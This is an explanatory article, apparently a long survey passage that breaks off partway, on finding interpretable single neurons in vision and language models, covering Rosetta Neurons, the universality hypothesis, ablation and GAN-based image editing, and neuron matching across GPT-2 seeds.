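# Rosetta Neurons and Language-Specific Neurons: Finding Interpretable Units in Vision and Language Models

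## What a neuron is and why researchers study single ones

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its output. One approach is to study the network's smallest working parts, its artificial neurons, and find out what makes each one respond. Most neurons have no clear explanation, but some do, and two lines of research have developed ways to find them. In one, researchers look for neurons that respond alike in separately trained networks. This work began with image models, and the neurons are called Rosetta Neurons after the Rosetta Stone, which carries one text in three scripts. In the other, researchers look inside a single multilingual language model for neurons that respond mainly to text in one or two languages. Both require choosing what to count as a neuron, and that choice differs slightly between architectures.

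### The feed-forward layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each token and update it in a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between token positions, then a feed-forward step, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. Each step adds its result to the token's vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

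The neurons sit in the feed-forward step. For GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write it as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{in}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{out}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the (normalised) vector at one token. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ turns it into a longer list of numbers, one per hidden unit. The function $\sigma$ is applied to each number separately. GPT-2 uses GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ then brings the list back to the original length. Neuron $j$ is the $j$-th entry of the list after $\sigma$, and its activation on this token is the number $\sigma(\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{in}}^{j}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_{\mathrm{in}}^{j})$.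 Row $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ determines which inputs make the neuron respond, and column $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ determines what it adds to the residual stream. The medium-sized GPT-2 has 98,304 neurons. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) counts about 2.29 million in the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2.

Researchers study the entries just after $\sigma$, rather than the layer's final output, because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. Mixing the entries before $\sigma$ would therefore change what the layer computes. Researchers say that the entries after $\sigma$ form a "privileged basis", whereas the output vector has no preferred axes of this kind. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that carries subject–verb agreement (the model should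 continue "The parents" with "are", not "is"). The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates from the layer's output. With a better method for ranking units, around 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. The paper hypothesises that the privileged basis explains why the neuron sets are smaller, and this seems a good explanation.

### Gated layers

Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models use a modified feed-forward layer that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced. Leaving out the bias terms, its most common form, SwiGLU, is

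$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\big[\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\mathbf{x}) \otimes W_{\mathrm{up}}\mathbf{x}\big]$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies two lists entry by entry and Swish is a smooth function much like GELU. Each neuron now has two sets of input weights. One produces a gate value $g$, the other a linear value $u$, and the activation is the product $\mathrm{Swish}(g)\cdot u$.

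Shazeer made the change because it lowered perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 5 is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. On a task of filling in missing stretches of text, SwiGLU lowered the logarithm of perplexity from 1.677 to 1.636, with a third fewer hidden units so that the third matrix added no parameters or computation. Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

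A GELU neuron can be strongly positive or roughly silent, but a gated neuron can also be strongly negative, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. For example, when $g = 4$, the activation is about 11.8 if $u = 3$ and about −11.8 if $u = -3$. The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second. The two cases can have quite different triggers, which complicates the study of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore treat every gated neuron as two features, one for each sign.

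Tang and colleagues don't record the full product. They call a neuron active whenever $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$ is above zero, regardless of $u$. A neuron with $g = 4$ and $u = 0$ therefore counts as active although it adds nothing to the residual stream, while a neuron with a slightly negative gate value counts as inactive but can still add a little. In gated models, their figures measure how often the gate value is positive, which is related to how much the neuron contributes but isn't the same.

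### Channels in image models

A convolutional network, the older standard design for images, slides a small block of weights across the picture and computes one number at each position. These numbers form an activation map, and the unit that produces the map is a channel. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained networks whose first layer has 96 channels with maps of 55 by 55 positions, and whose fifth layer has 256 channels with maps of 13 by 13. Each channel counts as one neuron and has an activation at every image position, just as a neuron in a language model has one at every token. A neuron in the fifth layer therefore has 169 activations per image.

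*Rosetta Neurons* (2023), by Amil Dravid and colleagues, follows this convention and again takes the values after the nonlinear function, because these gave the most distinct maps. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and handle each patch as a token, so their feed-forward neurons also have activation maps, with one value per patch.

### One meaning or several

A monosemantic neuron responds to one coherent feature of the input. The best-studied examples are the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues describe in *Zoom In* (2020). Each detector responds to curved edges at one orientation. Three tests support this interpretation. The neurons respond to synthetic curves but not to straight lines. When the researchers rotated an image, one detector's activation fell as that of the detector for the next orientation rose. They also set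 weights by hand to implement a curve detector, and it behaved much like the original.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. In the same network, neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Visualisations of what activates it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets separately, so it isn't detecting some subtle property they share. Neurons like this make a network very hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

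The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1. One layer contains a clean car detector, built from windows above and wheels below, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This works because a space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Cars and dogs also seldom appear in the same place, so later layers can tell the two apart.

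Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) build on this picture in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They propose that features compete for a limited number of neurons. The features most useful for prediction each get a neuron nearly to themselves, and the rest share. If that is right, two networks trained on similar data should have dedicated neurons for the same features but combine the remaining features differently. This is a theoretical reason to expect neurons with a counterpart in another network to be easier to interpret, since they are more likely to represent mainly one feature.

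How polysemantic a neuron looks also depends on which of its activations you look at. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well an evaluator could tell a neuron's activating examples from other examples in Google's Gemma 3 4B. When they used only the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as the features of a transcoder, a network trained separately to imitate a feed-forward layer using sparser units. When they sampled from the whole range of activations, neurons scored noticeably worse. Most papers present a neuron by showing its top examples, which makes it look less polysemantic than it is.

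### Changing a neuron to see what it does

A neuron can be active on French text even if the model doesn't depend on it to process French. Researchers test for this dependence with interventions such as ablation, which sets the neuron's activation to zero. They then measure how much worse the model performs, often as a rise in perplexity.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear example in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They found six neurons, spread over six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential", but without the six neurons it predicts "crucial". Across 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the probability of the model's first choice averaged 0.57, and removing the six neurons shifted it by 0.42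 on average. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. In the reverse test, they kept the six neurons, plus four that are important on a large share of all prompts, and zeroed the other 86,000 or so neurons in those six layers. The predictions barely changed.

Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage. They are redundant, and the error appears only once several are removed. So if ablating a single neuron has no effect, that is weak evidence that the neuron has no role, and a fair test often has to remove a group. Setting a neuron to zero can also give the rest of the network an input that rarely occurs, and some of the damage then comes from that unusual input. For this reason, Arora and colleagues mostly use the neuron's average activation instead of zero.

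Steering changes activations while the model runs to change its output, not merely to break it. Arora and colleagues studied questions in which the model is given a city and must name the capital of its state. They found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate step from city to state, and they changed the model's answer by altering these neurons.

### Early work on vision networks

Interpreting single neurons needed justification, because any direction in a layer's activation space, meaning any weighted mixture of its neurons, might look just as meaningful. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Network Dissection*. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each channel, they marked the positions where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent and compared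 the marked area with the labelled area for each concept. The score was the overlap divided by the combined area, and a channel counted as a detector if its score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, but the ranking of networks held up when they changed it.

Then they rotated the activations of one layer at random, replacing its 256 channels with 256 mixtures of them. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it and keep the network's output identical. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. This suggests that concepts align with individual neurons more than with random mixtures of them, at least in that layer of that network.

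The method's weakness is that it scores a channel as uninterpretable if the channel responds cleanly to something Broden doesn't label. Human raters accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic labels in the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures covered little of what the channels detect, compared with 71 per cent in the fifth.

Comparison between networks offers a way around labels, and here Li and colleagues had already made a start. They trained four copies of AlexNet, the network that had set off the deep-learning boom in image recognition, from four random starting points. All four reached between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent accuracy. Had they learned the same features? The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so unit 12 in one copy has no reason to resemble unit 12 in another, and one has to search for counterparts. Li and colleagues did this with the Pearson correlation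 between activations,

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i - \mu_i)(v_j - \mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the activations of the two neurons on the same inputs, $\mu$ their means and $\sigma$ their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores scale: if one neuron always responds exactly ten times as strongly as another, their correlation is 1.

The best-matched units had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features recurred and others appeared in only one network. Matches were closest in the first layer and poorest in the fourth. When Li and colleagues matched the units so that no two shared a partner, some pairings became much worse. They suspected that one network might use, say, six units to cover human faces where another used five. One unit would then have no partner even though both networks represent faces, so correlations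 between single neurons can miss this agreement.

### The universality hypothesis

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, generalized from such observations and proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that analogous features and circuits (the weighted connections that link features) form across different models and tasks. They called the hypothesis speculative and their evidence anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They warned that the main risk was mistaking correlated features for the same feature. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would correlate strongly across a set of photographs, even though they detect different things.

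If the hypothesis holds in a strong form, researchers could compile a kind of "periodic table of visual features" and look up the parts of each new model. If it's mostly false, they have to start again with every model, and detailed work on single neurons makes sense only for a few important models. Gurnee and colleagues suggested looking first at features that recur across models. Even if only some features are universal, those are probably the more fundamental ones. This approach also avoids the limitation of Network Dissection, which needed a list of concepts drawn up in advance.

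Universality can mean that two networks give the same outputs, reach them by the same steps, hold the same information, or contain individual components that do the same job. Gurnee and colleagues separate these levels. Neuron matching directly addresses the last, which is the most demanding, and networks can share a great deal without meeting it. Earlier studies, mostly of vision models, had reached mixed conclusions, with some finding very low similarity between networks that differed only in their initial weights. Dravid and colleagues caution that shared neurons don't capture all shared computation, since some of it may run through attention or through directions that no single neuron represents.

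### Two separate questions

Recurring across models and preferring a language are separate properties of a neuron, and neither implies the other. To test for recurrence, researchers give two networks the same inputs and check whether the activations of some neuron in the second correlate with those of the neuron in the first. Tang and colleagues measure language preference within one network, using a score based on how often the neuron is active on text in each language.

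Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. It recurs in copies of the model trained from other random starting points, but it isn't specific to one language, because many languages use commas. Conversely, a neuron in LLaMA-2 could respond only to Vietnamese and have no counterpart in any other model. Its language score would be just as good, because the score is computed from a single model. Many neurons will be neither shared across models nor specific to a language. The closest example in this literature of a neuron that is both may be one that Dravid and colleagues found in Pythia-6.9B, an open research model. It has a counterpart in OPT, a model family from Meta, and responds very selectively to JavaScript, which is a programming language rather than a human one.

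## Matching neurons across vision models

Li and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture and training task, and looked for a neuron's counterpart only in the same layer of the other network. *Rosetta Neurons* extends the search to models that differ in both architecture and task, including some that recognise images and some that produce them. This makes counterparts harder to find. A colour detector might sit in an early layer of one model and a late layer of another, and its activations might run from 0 to 1 in the first and from 0 to 50 in the second. One model might also have several nearly identical neurons where another has one. Dravid's team compared every neuron with every other so that matches could be found in any layer, used correlation so that differences in scale would not affect the match, and clustered the near-duplicates.

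### The eight models

Three of the models are generative adversarial networks (GANs): BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL. A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image. During training, a second network classifies images as real or generated, and the generator's weights change so that more of its images pass as real.

The other five models take an image as input. The team calls them discriminative models, a term unrelated to the discriminator network in a GAN. One is a ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Two more, another ResNet50 and a vision transformer, were trained on ImageNet without labels using a method called DINO. The fourth, MAE, is a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden patches of an image. The last is the ResNet50 version of OpenAI's CLIP,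 trained to match images from the web with their captions.

### Correlating the activation maps

The team drew 1,600 random latent codes, generated an image from each and recorded the generator's activation maps. They then fed the images to a discriminative model and recorded its activation maps. The generator has to come first because it can't take an existing photograph as input, while the other models can take any image it makes.

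Map sizes differ between layers and between models. If one unit has an 8-by-8 map and the other a 14-by-14 map, the smaller map has to grow to 14 by 14, and interpolation between the old positions fills in the new ones. The similarity between generator unit $j$ and discriminative unit $k$ is then the Pearson correlation over all images $i$ and positions $x$:

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,x} \frac{G^{j}_{i,x}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\cdot\frac{D^{k}_{i,x}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

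$G^{j}_{i,x}$ and $D^{k}_{i,x}$ are the two activations, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each unit's mean and standard deviation over the whole set, and $N$ is the number of combinations of image and position. With 14-by-14 maps and 1,600 images, $N$ is 313,600. (The formula printed in *Rosetta Neurons* leaves out the factor $1/N$ and calls the result a distance. Dravid and colleagues print the standard version in their 2026 paper. In both papers the "nearest" neighbours are the most correlated ones.)

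Because the sum runs over positions as well as images, two neurons correlate well only if they activate in the same places in the same images. Suppose one neuron fires on dogs' noses and another on their tails. Their activations could correlate well if averaged over each whole image, because both are high when there is a dog, but they would correlate poorly when compared position by position.

Correlation measures only linear dependence, so it could miss a counterpart that responds to the same thing in a different way. To check for this, Li and colleagues repeated their matching with mutual information, which captures any statistical dependence. In the first layer, seven of the eight best-matched pairs stayed the same. This was a small check on similar networks, but it gives no reason to think correlation missed much.

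Using generated images instead of real ones changes some matches but not most of them, even though the discriminative models learned from photographs. Dravid and colleagues later tested this with two discriminative models, which can be matched on either kind of image. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, generated images yielded about 93 per cent as many matches as real ones. The overlap between the two sets, meaning the number of matches in both divided by the number in at least one, was about 0.8.

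The number of images may matter more. In the same paper, the matches between one generator and one discriminative model stabilized only as the number of images approached 50,000. A set of 1,600 is much smaller, so some of the matches from 2023 might change with more data. But many of those sets contained only one kind of object, such as churches, and a narrow set may need fewer images.

### Keeping mutual nearest neighbours

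Every generator unit has a most correlated unit in the other model, even if nothing there really resembles it. The team therefore kept a pair only if the choice was mutual. Let $\mathrm{NN}_K(j; D)$ be the $K$ units of model $D$ that correlate most with unit $j$. The set of matches is

$$B_K(G,D) = \{(j,k) : k \in \mathrm{NN}_K(j;D) \ \text{and}\ j \in \mathrm{NN}_K(k;G)\}$$

and the team used $K=5$. Candidates come from all layers of the other model at once.

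The rule comes from template matching, the task of finding a patch of one image in another. *Best-Buddies Similarity* (Oron, Dekel and colleagues, 2016) treats each patch as a set of points and counts the "best buddies", pairs in which each point is the other's nearest neighbour. It shows that, for points on a line, two points are most likely to be best buddies if both sets come from the same distribution. Points without a true counterpart, such as background that appears in only one image, are mostly left out of the count.

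*Rosetta Neurons* relies on this result to argue that the rule discards noisy matches. The result motivates the rule but does not guarantee that it works here, because the analysis assumes that the points are independent and that $K = 1$, while neurons in one network often respond alike and *Rosetta Neurons* uses $K = 5$. The filter was also imperfect in the original setting. Oron and colleagues built a toy example with two sets that shared a foreground but had different backgrounds. In the set where foreground and background were well separated, 95 per cent of the best-buddy points belonged to the foreground, compared with 60 per cent in the set where they overlapped. The paper also notes that best buddies need not correspond in meaning.

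### A worked example

Take a generator with three units, G1 to G3, and a classifier with three units, D1 to D3, with these correlations:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| G2 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| G3 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

With $K=1$, only each unit's best match counts. In the rows, D1 is the best match for both G1 and G2, and D3 is the best match for G3. In the columns, the best matches for D1, D2 and D3 are G1, G2 and G3, respectively. Two pairs are mutual, G1–D1 and G3–D3. G2 has no partner because D1 correlates more strongly with G1, and G2 correlates more strongly with D1 than with D2. The matching therefore drops G2–D1, which has a correlation of 0.78, but keeps G3–D3, which has a correlation of 0.61.

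With $K=2$, a pair counts if each unit is among the other's top two matches. G1 and G2 both have D1 and D2 as their top two, and D1 and D2 both have G1 and G2 as theirs, which gives four pairs. G3–D3 is still mutual, making five in total. D2 is G3's second-best match (0.22) and G2 is D3's (0.15), but neither pair counts because D2 and G2 each have two better matches.

One of the five pairs is G1–D2, with a correlation of only 0.31. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that a straight-line fit explains, so G1 accounts for about a tenth of the variance in D2. Few people would call these neurons counterparts, but the rule keeps them because it ranks candidates and sets no minimum correlation. In a real network, a unit has thousands of candidates, so reaching the top five is much harder than reaching the top two of three, but a weak pair can still qualify if neither unit has a better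 match.

The rule always returns at least one pair, because the two neurons with the highest correlation in the whole table are always a mutual match, however low that correlation is. In a later paper, Dravid and colleagues measured how many matches arise by chance by scrambling the input positions of one model, so that the correlations compared activations on unrelated inputs. Roughly 20 to 100 pairs still matched, even at $K=1$. The 2023 paper has no such control, so one can't tell how many of its pairs would still match after scrambling at $K=5$. The later paper uses $K=1$ by default and finds more pairs as $K$ rises.

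### From pairs to a dictionary of concepts

To find neurons that recur in many models, the team matched each discriminative model with the same generator and kept the generator units that had a partner in every one of them:

$$R(G, D_1, \dots, D_m) = \{(j, k_1, \dots, k_m) : (j,k_i) \in B_K(G, D_i)\ \text{for every}\ i\}$$

Suppose a second classifier, with units E1 to E3, is added to the example at $K=1$. If G1 matches E2 and G3 matches none of the new units, the only result is the triple G1–D1–E2. G3 is dropped even though it still matches D3. The method therefore excludes any concept that four discriminative models share but the fifth lacks, as well as any concept without a matching unit in the generator.

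The discriminative models are never compared with each other, and a good match with the generator on both sides doesn't ensure a good match between them. If two units correlate with a third at $a$ and $b$, their own correlation can be as low as

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, this minimum is 0.62. If both are 0.6, it is −0.28, so two units could share a partner and still tend to respond in different places. Most pairs will be above the minimum, but weak links are a bigger problem in a chain than in a single pair.

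The last step merges duplicates. Several generator units may respond to the same concept, such as edges or faces, and each can have its own set of partners. The team matched the generator with itself by the same mutual rule and put two entries in one cluster if their generator units were neighbours. In the example, G1 and G2 correlate with D1 at 0.82 and 0.78, so their correlation with each other is at least 0.28 and probably much higher. They could well be two versions of one detector, and clustering them avoids counting one concept twice. Such duplicates also explain why the team wanted $K$ above 1, since with $K=1$ either G1 or G2 would have had no partner.

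Typically, around 50 concepts remained per dataset. A dataset is often a single ImageNet class, such as churches, goldfish, espresso or Briards (a breed of sheepdog), and for StyleGAN2 it is a collection of cat or horse pictures. The dictionary for tench, a fish that people in the pictures tend to be holding up, includes the fish, a person's head, hand and shirt, and also contours, shading and skin tone. Unlike Network Dissection, the method needs no labels, and the team named the concepts afterwards by looking at the maps.

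*Rosetta Neurons* locates four of these concepts in StyleGAN2 and the five discriminative models. The unit for the colour red is in layer 9 of the generator, but in layers 0 and 1 of the two vision transformers. The other three concepts are in layers 5 and 6 of the generator and layers 6 to 11 of the transformers. This makes sense because a generator works from coarse layout to fine detail, and a recognition model works roughly in the opposite direction. A search restricted to layers at the same depth would have missed the match for red.

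The paper concludes that certain visual concepts are inherent in the natural world and that models learn them whatever their task or architecture. The evidence is a little weaker than the variety of models suggests. Six of the eight were trained on ImageNet, so their common concepts could partly reflect that dataset. StyleGAN-XL's training also relied on image classifiers. *StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger, 2022) explains that the model's discriminators receive only the features that two pretrained classifiers extract from images, and that the training objective directly includes a third classifier's class prediction. Some agreement between StyleGAN-XL and a ResNet50 classifier might come from this training. The StyleGAN2 results are better evidence because that generator was trained on cat or horse pictures outside ImageNet, without using classifiers in this way.

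The dictionaries show matches within one kind of image. Two neurons match on pictures of tench if they respond similarly to the parts of those pictures, but they might behave quite differently on pictures of churches. Only a test on mixed images could show whether the same pairs match in general.

### Inverting an image through matched neurons

A recognition model can only show which parts of an existing picture activate a neuron, while a generator can draw what the neuron responds to. The matches let researchers use the generator's pictures to study the recognition model's neurons. The technique is a form of inversion, the search for a latent code from which the generator produces a given image or a close approximation.

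In the usual form, a program starts with some latent code, compares the generated image with the target and adjusts the code step by step to reduce the difference. The generator's weights stay fixed. Dravid's team replaced the comparison of images with a comparison of activations. They ran the target image $I$ through a discriminative model, recorded the maps of its matched units and searched for a code $z$ for which the generator's matched units had similar maps:

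$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z}\ \big[-L_{\mathrm{act}}(z, I) + \alpha L_{\mathrm{reg}}(z)\big]$$

The second term penalises large values in the latent code, with a weight $\alpha$. The first rewards agreement, averaged over all matched pairs $B$:

$$L_{\mathrm{act}}(z, I) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(j,k)\in B}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x} \frac{G^{j}_{x}(z)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\cdot\frac{D^{k}_{x}(I)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $M$ is the number of positions in the map, again added to make the inner sum an average. The score resembles the correlation used for matching, but its means and standard deviations come from the full set of images, not just this one, so it can fall outside the range from −1 to 1. For example, a position where both units are three standard deviations above their means contributes 9. For a fixed target, the score rises when the generator's unit becomes more active where the discriminative unit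 is above its mean, or less active where that unit is below its mean. The search therefore aligns where the two units are active without requiring their maps to be equal.

If both maps show activity but in different places, the feature moves in the generated image. For example, a nose on the left shifts to where the target's nose is. If only one map shows activity, the feature appears or disappears.

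Restricting the sum to one pair gives a picture of what that pair responds to. The team repeated the search from several random codes to get different images that all fit the same map, then looked for what the images had in common. One unit had been active on a red hat, and the generated images for it shared the colour, not the hat. This helps with the problem of correlated features that Olah and colleagues had warned about, because the generator can produce examples in which one feature appears without the other.

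The method also works on pictures unlike anything in the generator's training data, because it never compares pixels. It turned sketches and cartoons into realistic images with a similar layout. When the team used photographs of dogs with a StyleGAN2 that could only produce cats, they got cats in the dogs' poses. The shared units for noses, ears and outlines transferred the pose. These are selected examples with no reported success rate, but they would be hard to explain if the matched units had nothing in common.

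### The test on ImageNet

For ordinary photographs the team measured whether the matches improve a standard inversion. They added the activation term to a loss $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ that compares the generated image with the target:

$$\arg\min_{z}\ \big[L_{\mathrm{rec}}(G(z), I) + \alpha L_{\mathrm{reg}}(z) - \beta L_{\mathrm{act}}(z, I)\big]$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$. The generator was StyleGAN-XL, and the baseline used only a perceptual loss, which compares images by the features that a pretrained network extracts from them. The test set was 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each class.

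| Inversion | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual loss only | 13.99 | 0.340 | 0.48 |
| With DINO matches | 15.06 | 0.360 | 0.45 |
| With CLIP matches | 15.20 | 0.362 | 0.44 |
| With matches across all models | 15.42 | 0.365 | 0.46 |

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the average squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale in decibels. SSIM compares local structure such as contrast, and LPIPS compares the features of a pretrained network to approximate how different two images look to people. The rise in PSNR from 13.99 to 15.42 means that the squared error fell by about 28 per cent. The typical pixel error fell from about 20 to about 17 per cent of the full brightness range, which is a real improvement, though the reconstruction remains rough.

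Requiring matches in more models evidently doesn't improve every measure. Using all the models gives the lowest pixel error, but CLIP matches alone give the best LPIPS, 0.44 against 0.46.

The team suggests that the activation term keeps the search from settling on a poor solution by acting directly on the generator's early layers, where it constrains the layout. The LPIPS scores give this some support. The baseline has the worst LPIPS of the four, even though it minimises a perceptual loss, which is a similar measure. An effective search should have been hard to beat on LPIPS, so the baseline's search was probably getting stuck.

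The table doesn't separate the value of the matches from the value of extra information. A discriminative model that sees the target image can supply useful information about it in many ways, such as through the features of a whole layer, and the team didn't compare their term with such an alternative. Pivotal tuning is also a more powerful technique for accurate reconstruction. It first finds a latent code and then adjusts the generator's weights around it, and Sauer and colleagues used it to reproduce photographs almost exactly. The advantage of the matched neurons is that one can edit them.

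### Editing images

To edit a generated image, the team recorded the activation maps of the generator's matched units, altered them and searched for a latent code that reproduced the altered maps. Each edit took 500 optimisation steps and less than five minutes on one A100 GPU.

To shift the picture, the researchers moved every map sideways and filled the gap with zeros. They moved larger maps by more positions, such as one on a 4-by-4 map and two on an 8-by-8 map, so that each shift covered the same share of the image. To zoom in, they doubled the size of each map and cropped it to the centre. They also duplicated an object by shifting one copy of the maps left and another right, then joining half of each. This last edit worked better when they started from a random latent code than from the original image's code.

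Removing an object takes only one or two units, which the team picked by hand. They set each unit's map to its minimum value everywhere and started the search from the original code. They emptied a glass of beer, reduced the stream of a fountain and cleared the food from a plate. Raising the values instead added a dog's tongue and the foam on an espresso. To show that the method extends to high resolution, they matched a face generator with the DINO vision transformer on 1,000 images, which took 45 minutes. After pivotal tuning on a real photograph, each edit took about 18 seconds.

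### What the edits show about cause

The edits don't establish that the chosen unit produces the beer, because the team never set the unit's activation directly. They changed the latent code, which could have changed every activation in the generator. Suppose one unit produces the beer, while a second receives the same signal from earlier layers but has no effect on the image. Lowering the second unit's activation through the latent code would weaken the shared signal, and the beer would vanish as it did in the examples.

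The edits are stronger evidence than a correlation over random images. The search could use any latent code that silenced the chosen unit. If the unit had been only loosely linked to beer, the search could have silenced it and left the beer in the glass. In the published examples, the object disappeared and much of the scene stayed, so the link held under optimisation. The paper shows examples but doesn't report how often the edits work.

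A direct test keeps the latent code fixed and forces the unit's activation to a chosen value. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, had already done this for GANs trained on scenes such as churches and conference rooms. They began by finding units whose maps overlapped with an object, but warned that such a unit "might not actually cause that output". To measure cause they forced a set of units $U$ on in one version of an image, $x_{\mathrm{on}}$, and off in another, $x_{\mathrm{off}}$, and compared how much of object $c$ each version contained:

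$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\mathrm{on}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\mathrm{off}})\big]$$

where $s_c$ marks the pixels that a separate model recognises as the object. They found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, and so they searched for effective sets. Turning off 20 of the 512 units in one layer removed most of the people, curtains or windows from conference rooms, with a different set for each. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Forcing on 20 units for doors produced a door on a building but not in the sky, so later layers can override what a unit contributes.

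Dravid's team found that editing units directly created artefacts in large GANs trained on varied images, so they changed the latent code instead. Because of the artefacts, it remains unclear whether the matched units themselves cause the concepts to appear. A fair test would zero the matched units for beer, keep the latent code fixed, and compare how much beer disappears with the effect of zeroing the same number of unmatched units in the same layer. All the edits were made in the generator, so they give no evidence about whether a discriminative model such as ResNet50 uses its own matched units to recognise anything.

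### Where the method fails

Two GANs can't be matched directly, because matching requires both models to process the same image and a GAN accepts only a latent code. The same code produces unrelated images in different GANs, and there is no simple way to make both produce a particular image. They can be linked through a discriminative model that has matches with both, but two neurons that each match a third may match each other only weakly. The two sets of matches are also based on different images.

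In 2023 the method also failed on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise over many steps. The team suspected that the partly cleaned image at each step determines the result more than any single unit does, so the units refine the picture instead of setting its layout. This guess fits the later success of Dravid and colleagues with diffusion models that need only one step.

The remaining weakness is the method's reliance on correlation. In the dictionary for Briards, one concept looked like a detector for the dog's tongue. But in one example picture where the tongue isn't visible, the matched units in StyleGAN-XL and the DINO ResNet50 were both active where it would normally be. The paper presents this as a risk of spurious correlation. Tongues appear in a predictable place below the nose, so a neuron that responds to the surroundings will look like a tongue detector in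 most pictures.

The two units still agreed in this picture, so the match may be sound and only the name wrong, since both could detect the lower part of a muzzle. A more serious error would be a match between a real tongue detector in one model and a muzzle detector in the other. In a set of Briard pictures where most tongues are showing, the two would correlate strongly and could easily be each other's nearest neighbours. Exposing this mistake would take pictures that separate the two features, such as dogs with closed mouths, and enough of them to affect the correlation.

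## Neurons that recur in language models trained from different seeds

The vision models that Dravid's team matched differed in architecture, task and sometimes training data, so any of these differences could explain why a neuron had no counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues set up a simpler comparison in language models, using five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The copies of each size had the same architecture and training data and differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting weights. Changing the seed is about the smallest change one can make, so the share of neurons that recur here should be a rough upper limit for models that differ in more ways.

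### Excess correlation

The team ran 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public text dataset drawn from many sources, through every model and correlated each neuron in model a with every neuron in any layer of models b, c, d and e. For GPT-2 medium, that is about 9.7 billion correlations per pair of models. Storing the activations would be impractical, since two such models produce around 20 trillion of them on this text. A Pearson correlation depends only on a few sums (of $x$, $y$, $x^2$, $y^2$ and $xy$), so the program could update these sums as it read the text and discard the activations.

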